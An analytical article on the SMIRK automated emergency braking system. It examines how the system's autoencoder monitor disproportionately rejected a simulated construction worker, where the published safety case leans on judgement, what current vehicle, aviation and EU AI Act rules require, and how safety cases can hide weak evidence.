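SMIRK has four robustness requirements. It must perform as required throughout its operating limits, and it must recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. None of these requirements has its own numerical threshold, so somebody has to decide how much worse a group's results may be before the requirement is broken.

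### A monitor that rejected a construction worker

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. Borg and colleagues trained the monitor on simulated people and set a threshold for rejection. It proved unreliable at close range, so it checks only objects at least 10 metres away. It does not reverse a rejection once it has made one.

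The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the verification data, shapes that were in neither network's training data. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections but caused 2,762 more misses, about nine for each false detection removed. This ratio would be different on a real road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian.

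These extra misses were not spread evenly. The verification data contained three simulated people, none of whom appeared in the training data, with about 67,500 images of each:

| Pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Almost all the images in which SMIRK missed the child were taken from more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that the requirements cover. The construction worker is a more serious problem, because the published counts imply that the monitored system missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit that it met overall. This is probably because the training data showed only people in casual and business clothes. The failure matters on a country road, where a person standing in the carriageway may well be a road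 worker.

Borg and colleagues broke down their results by distance, speed, sex, age and visibility. They checked that the limits still held for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. The "male" group in this data set consists only of the construction worker, and its results look good when averaged over all distances. The monitored system also missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, which Borg and colleagues attributed to the known difficulty of recognising partly hidden people.

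They then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four encounters with the construction worker. Those four passes give only limited reassurance, because a system that failed in half of such encounters would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time. In two of the 25, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Both counted as passes because the test required the car to start braking, not to avoid a collision.

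### Where the argument depends on judgement

Hawkins and colleagues identify several decisions that developers must justify and that no test can settle. These include whether the hazard analysis gave the classifier the right requirements, whether the numbers capture what those requirements mean, and whether the test scenarios represent real use. The SMIRK safety case offers a justification for each, but some are weak.

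The 93% limit comes from a worked example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that it was achievable and suited SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths. The list of people who might be on the road came from the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

The most doubtful step is relying on the driver as the fallback. When the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control. Borg and colleagues reason that a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. But emergency braking is most useful when the driver has not seen the pedestrian and so cannot serve as the fallback. SMIRK also cannot warn the driver that it has withheld braking.

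AMLAS requires developers to monitor their assumptions about the environment, such as daylight. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder whole images, an approach that showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't reject the simple shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, and no other component they describe checks the light or weather. SMIRK therefore cannot detect when it is outside its narrow operating limits.

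Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their simulated data. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the detector saw very few of the harmless objects that might cause ghost braking. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, so real radar might have given different results. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment work to change the most. They also removed most of the record of which partner did what, because the companies feared liability. That would be a serious gap in a real safety case, since a reviewer needs to know who made each judgement.

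### What the standards require

The standards for road vehicles and aircraft ask for this kind of argument, but leave most of the numbers to the developer.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with road vehicles that cause harm without any component breaking, for example because a camera cannot recognise an unusual object. Developers identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and test the known ones. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter any that remain unknown. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function.

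In December 2024, ISO published a specification for AI in production vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO's summary, it covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures to control failures, and the evidence needed for a safety argument. The specification is still available, but ISO marked it as due for revision on 10 February 2026. In March, ISO listed a proposed second part, on general requirements, as abandoned.

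The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance as a concept paper. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the paper's first version as the agency's first usable guidance for machine learning that assists a human. In an expanded version, published in 2024, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the limits for which they have shown adequate performance, and to add protection if the other evidence leaves too much risk. EASA also managed a two-year research project to find practical ways to meet its requirements for "learning assurance", the evidence that training has produced a suitable model.

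The industry standard that should supply more of the detail is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart, has worked on AI since 2019. The draft standard was open for comment until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish a supporting guide in mid-2027.

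The EU AI Act (2024) is a law that covers many industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

Article 15 does not apply to these systems yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment extending the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators wanted the supporting standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles'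 *AI Act*. Even after those dates, under the 2024 text, the article will apply to cars and civil aircraft only through later rules for those industries. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the Navy's classifiers.

| | Fixed success rate? | Results by condition? | Runtime monitor? | Fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No, the developer sets the acceptable risk | Developers assess each known triggering condition, with no set format for results | If the analysis shows a need | If the analysis shows a need |
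| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, the developer derives the requirements | No set list of conditions | One possible design measure | One possible design measure |
| EASA guidance | No, it follows from the system's safety assessment | Evidence must cover the operating limits | Yes, for inputs outside the limits | If too much risk remains |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not final | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, but the provider must declare the accuracy | No | No | Optional, as one way to achieve robustness |

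None of the published documents requires anything like the Navy exercise's table of success rates for each mix of attributes, because a limit that suits emergency braking would be wrong for a landing system, and the important conditions also differ between the two. But a developer could declare a single overall accuracy under Article 15, so a buyer who wants a breakdown should put it in the contract.

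### Where machine learning and safety engineering conflict

The National Academies committee's main finding in 2025 was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. It saw little contact between the two groups, and considered machine-learning researchers willing to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks. Safety engineers are sceptical of machine learning, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of it.

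The technical conflict between the professions starts with training, which usually minimises average error and so can produce more mistakes on rare inputs in return for fewer on common ones. A safety engineer may care most about the rare inputs. The National Academies committee therefore recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each according to the possible harm, and collecting enough data to meet it. Nagy's tables apply a similar idea to attributes, but the committee goes further by asking for the data to be built around the scenarios from the start.

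Unfamiliar inputs are harder to fit into safety engineering. The committee wants every learned component to have a detector for them. But once developers collect an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer unfamiliar. They can hold some objects back to test the detector, as Borg and colleagues did with cubes and pyramids, but nobody can check before the system is in use whether the unfamiliar objects it encounters will resemble those held back.

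Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, while the committee argues that a system with imperfect sensors should take it into account when choosing what to do. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again when it is closer. SMIRK can only brake fully or not at all. Gentle braking or a warning when the monitor rejects an object might have protected the construction worker without the full danger of ghost braking.

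### Can a safety case make weak evidence look strong?

Critics object that people who write safety cases set out to show that a system is safe, and so tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She recommended looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

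The SMIRK safety case carries the same risk, even if it was written in good faith, because a long, orderly argument can make failures harder to notice. It has 34 kinds of supporting document, formal inspections and a diagram for every stage. Yet readers have to compare several tables to discover that the system missed its written requirement on runs of images, or that the monitor kept rejecting one of the three people in the final test.

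Defenders of safety cases reply that independent review can correct the bias. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, and in the SMIRK project it was done by engineers from a partner company that had not worked on the model. But they used test data from the same simulator and judged the results against the project's own limits, so they could not easily question the data or the limits. The National Academies committee recommends more separation, with the verification team writing its own data requirements and collecting its own data. It also recommends that several teams draw up requirements independently to see whether they agree. An outside team might have asked early on why the only road worker was in the final test set.

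A safety case can also include the evidence against it. AMLAS requires developers to log the errors they expect the model to make, so that they can design a response to each. SMIRK's log lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's unreliability at close range, but not the construction worker. A stricter rule would be to print the result for the worst group next to every claim. "SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres" would then appear beside the figure of about 9% for the construction worker, and the developers would have to fix the problem, narrow the claim or explain why the result is acceptable.

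Outsiders can find the weak points in the SMIRK safety case because Borg and colleagues published the detailed results, which manufacturers rarely do.

The remaining option is to keep revising the safety case after the system enters service. The National Academies committee calls for an "outer loop", in which operators detect new kinds of input, collect examples, retrain the model and verify it again. Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for every update, but AMLAS leaves most of the detail on operational evidence to other guidance.

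Updating a safety case works only if someone decides in advance which results would overturn its argument. Suppose the case assumes that the monitor wrongly rejects 3% of pedestrians, and the operator checks a random sample of rejections each month. If the true figure is 9%, the operator might have agreed to switch the function off or restrict where it operates until the developer repairs it. Without such a rule, the developer can add a paragraph explaining the new figure and leave the conclusion unchanged.
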